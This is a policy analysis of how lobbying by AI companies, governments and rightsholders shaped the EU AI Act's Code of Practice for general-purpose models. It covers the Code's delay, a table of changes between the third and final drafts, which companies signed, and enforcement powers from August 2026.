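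This is stronger evidence than STM's general remark about Spain that a government contributed to the copyright changes. But rightsholders had made the same complaint a month earlier, and Urtasun wrote that he was joining them. There is moderate evidence that the shared demand influenced the chairs, but only weak evidence that his letter had a separate effect. He was also writing as culture minister, and it is not known whether Spain's representatives on the AI Board took the same position.

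### The Commission's own priorities

The Commission had its own reasons to want a lighter Code. According to Chatham House, Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness called regulatory barriers in technology "onerous" and included the AI Act among them. The turn to competitiveness therefore began before Trump returned to office and before Meta threatened not to sign.

Virkkunen's February promise of no "extra burden" may have been a response to Meta and Google, which had criticised the Code a week earlier, but a commissioner with a simplification agenda would have said the same anyway. The next draft only partly kept the promise. The chairs dropped the performance indicators and halved the frequency of Framework reviews, but they also widened the duty to have outsiders assess models, a duty Google had just criticised.

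Fortune (2025) reported in March that some of the Act's negotiators suspected the Commission of wanting to please the Trump administration. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told Kroet that the Commission's own "obsession" with simplification and competitiveness was opening the door to lobbying. If he is right, the companies' influence can't be neatly separated from that of officials, because the lobbying worked better on officials who already agreed with it.

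American policy could also have led Europeans to ask for a softer Code even if Washington had never sent a letter about it. CEPA, a Washington think tank, described European leaders who feared being left behind if the US kept its rules light while the EU brought in strict ones.

### What could a company gain by refusing?

If no major developer had signed the voluntary code, it would have been a public failure for the Commission. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some people in the EU had made large companies' signatures "the currency of the Code's success", which allowed those companies to weaken it by threatening not to sign. In May, an AI Office official said it was important for companies to sign but could not say whether they would (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*).

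The Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on the policy blog of the industry group CCIA, argued that companies would sign only if the Code stuck strictly to the Act, because a Code that demanded more would leave signatories worse off than companies that refused. This is a fair point about incentives, even for companies that want strict rules, because they would be accepting costs that a competitor could avoid.

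Laura Caroli made a similar argument from outside industry early in 2025. In CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, she warned that a code written "against" industry would have no legitimacy, but she also pointed out that the AI Office could set the rules itself if the Code wasn't ready by 2 August. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had more leverage than it was using, since it could adopt the Code, perhaps in a stricter version, without the companies' signatures.

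Neither the Commission nor the companies had a good alternative to agreement. The Commission would have had to write binding rules quickly, after spending most of a year on a process that was supposed to make them unnecessary. Companies would have faced the Act's duties from August without an agreed way to meet them.

A company that refuses to sign doesn't avoid much either. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must still report its own measures to the AI Office and is expected to explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. For example, a company that refuses because it dislikes the rule on outside testing doesn't have to search publicly for testers. But the AI Office can ask why tests by the company's own staff are good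 enough, and the Code is the obvious standard for judging the answer.

Refusing to sign was also a weaker threat because providers wanted different things. Caroli reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that outside assessment should be mandatory. If some leading developers were willing to sign, the Commission could do without the signature of one that refused.

Companies keep some leverage after signing, because the European Commission lets them withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated version, so negotiations can restart with each revision.

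### Why was the Code ten weeks late?

An official told Kroet that the Commission missed the 2 May deadline because it had received requests to keep the consultations open longer. STM quotes the AI Office as wanting to "prioritise extended feedback cycles as requested by all stakeholders", but also links the delay to both technology companies and rightsholders being unhappy with the draft.

The requests may well have been real, but the AI Office never opened another written round, so further feedback had to come through meetings and letters. This favoured companies and governments that could get the attention of the chairs or the Commission.

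There is little evidence that the US letter caused the delay, although the press revealed it a week before the 2 May deadline. Because the third draft was late, the chairs had less than five weeks between the end of comments and the deadline. The same stage had taken them nearly eight weeks in the previous round, and this time they had to produce a text that the AI Office and the AI Board could approve.

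The Commission's statements also suggest that the date was slipping gradually. Kroet reported in late April that the Commission had recently given May or June as the date for the final Code in a consultation, while the AI Office promised it by email only "ahead of August". There is moderate evidence that dissatisfaction on several sides contributed to the delay, but only weak evidence that the US letter caused it. The Americans had asked for a pause in the Act, but the duties for model providers began on 2 August 2025 as planned.

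The delay did change who could still influence the code. Urtasun's letter became public on 30 April, about three weeks after Microsoft sent out its paper on the third draft. If the chairs had met the deadline, they would have had little time to act on the paper and almost none to act on the letter.

### Did the pressure soften the final text?

The table lists the main changes between March and July and the demands they most resemble.

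| Change from the third draft to the final text | Effect on providers | Matching demand |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing only for risks where the model isn't similarly safe | Eased | Partial: Google and Microsoft wanted it voluntary |
| No separate assessment of each planned model | Eased | Microsoft |
| Near misses become one example of data to report | Eased | Partial: Microsoft wanted reporting voluntary |
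| Narrower documentation of harmful content and personal data | Eased | Microsoft |
| Measure on third-party datasets deleted | Eased | Criticism from all sides |
| Publication of risk summaries only where necessary | Eased | Providers' earlier legal objection |
| Forecasts only for the next risk tier | Eased | None known |
| Protection of whistleblowers becomes an example | Eased | None known |
| Companies must list and analyse possible rights risks | Tightened | MEPs and civil society |
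| Firm duties on piracy sites, opt-outs and complaints | Tightened | Rightsholders, Spain's culture minister |
| Yearly check that a company followed its Framework | Tightened | None known; providers had opposed such checks |
| Model Reports updated at least every six months | Tightened | None known; providers had opposed fixed intervals |
| 14 days to answer downstream companies | Tightened | None known |
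| Incident records kept for five years | Tightened | None known |

Some rows matter more than others, so counting them would not show who won. For example, deleting the dataset measure probably matters more to a company than having to keep incident records for two extra years.

Among the providers' requests, those in Microsoft's April paper most closely match the changes to the Code. Microsoft named particular measures and explained what it wanted instead, as lobbying papers ordinarily do. The US government's reported request for more flexibility would match almost any easing of the Code, so no single easing is good evidence that the chairs followed it. The same is true of Meta's complaint that the Code went beyond the Act. The chairs' drafting record is therefore better evidence that detailed objections influenced the Code than that threats did.

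Google's February complaint was specific enough to check against the drafts. Most of the late copyright changes went against providers, although the deletion of the dataset measure helped them. Outside testing remained mandatory.

Industry got some of the changes CCIA asked for in a blog post written after the third draft came out, but on other points the rules became stricter. CCIA objected to duties that apply while a company is still developing a model, and the chairs dropped one of those but kept others. It wanted better protection for trade secrets, which received more emphasis in July. It also complained about opt-out methods imposed on developers, but the chairs then made compliance with recognised opt-outs a firm duty. After CCIA criticised vague duties to give downstream companies "additional information", the chairs set a deadline for answering downstream requests.

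None of this rules out a general political effect. The chairs may have held back from proposing stricter rules because they expected companies to refuse them, and the drafts would not show this. Opposing pressures may also have hidden each other's effects. Without the protests from MEPs, rightsholders and Spain, the final text might have been much softer than the March draft.

Much of the easing had already happened by March. Meta and Google criticised the Code between the second and third drafts, so their criticism could have contributed. But they spoke after the period for written comments had closed, and by then providers had made many of the same objections in more detail. The evidence that the public threats added anything to those objections is weak.

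The late concession that let companies sign individual chapters of the Code may have been aimed at reluctant signatories. In May, the AI Office official told Kroet that signing only parts of the Code had "not been put on the table yet", but by July companies could do so. This is moderate evidence that the Commission wanted to make signing easier, though it doesn't show that any particular company had asked for the option.

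### Who signed?

Euronews reported that 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025 (*Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). Not counting xAI, an earlier version of the European Commission's list had 28 names, and the current one has 21. Eight names, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, are gone, and AI Studio Delta is new. The list gives no reasons for the changes. No large developer has left it, so the lower total is little evidence of a change in support for the Code among the companies that matter most for systemic risk.

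Meta announced its final refusal on 18 July 2025. Kaplan wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reports. He had raised essentially the same objection in February, and the chairs had revised the text twice since then. Either the revisions did not address Meta's concerns, or Meta had other reasons for staying out. Before the final text appeared, Nemitz and Oueslati had suggested that US companies used refusal to signal support for their government. That could explain Meta's decision, but most other large American developers signed the whole Code. In May, the AI Office official had also seen no sign that American companies were pulling back because of the new administration.

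Alibaba and DeepSeek are missing from the list too. Alibaba had met Peukert about the third draft, so it knew of the Code and had a chance to influence it.

xAI's partial signature is harder to interpret. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported its decision on 31 July. The safety chapter, the only one it accepted, is the longest and contains the rules on outside testing that other companies had wanted to make voluntary. For xAI at least, the safety rules were not the obstacle.

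The best evidence from a company that the text had moved in industry's direction is *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, in which Google said the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals than where it began". Google was comparing it with the start of the process, so the statement covers the concessions in December and March as well as July. Google also had reason to sound satisfied enough to justify signing while still raising concerns to press for further changes.

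The signatures show that most leading developers were willing to accept the final text, but not that the concessions were necessary. Mistral had asked for a two-year delay to the Act and signed the Code anyway. Chatham House thinks many companies signed despite their protests because they did not want to risk non-compliance or damage to their reputations. On that view, some companies would have signed a stricter version, and the Commission could have conceded less. Nobody can say how many would have signed, because companies never had to decide whether to sign the March draft.

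### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, the date set in the Act, so the companies that wanted a delay did not get one for this part of the law. The Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

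These powers cover providers wherever they are based and whether or not they signed. Meta avoided the Code's specific commitments but has to satisfy the same regulator. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative and says that the Office assumed in its first formal requests that companies had used the time to prepare. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its model testing.

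People who work with providers can now report possible violations through a secure whistleblower tool, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The March draft would have required companies to tell their workers about this kind of channel.

American pressure may matter more for enforcement than it did for the drafting. In May 2025, the EU AI Act Newsletter mentioned a Trump administration executive order that threatened tariffs on countries that fine US technology companies. Because the threat concerned fines, it gave the chairs little reason to reword a measure, but the Commission has a reason to hesitate before fining an American provider.
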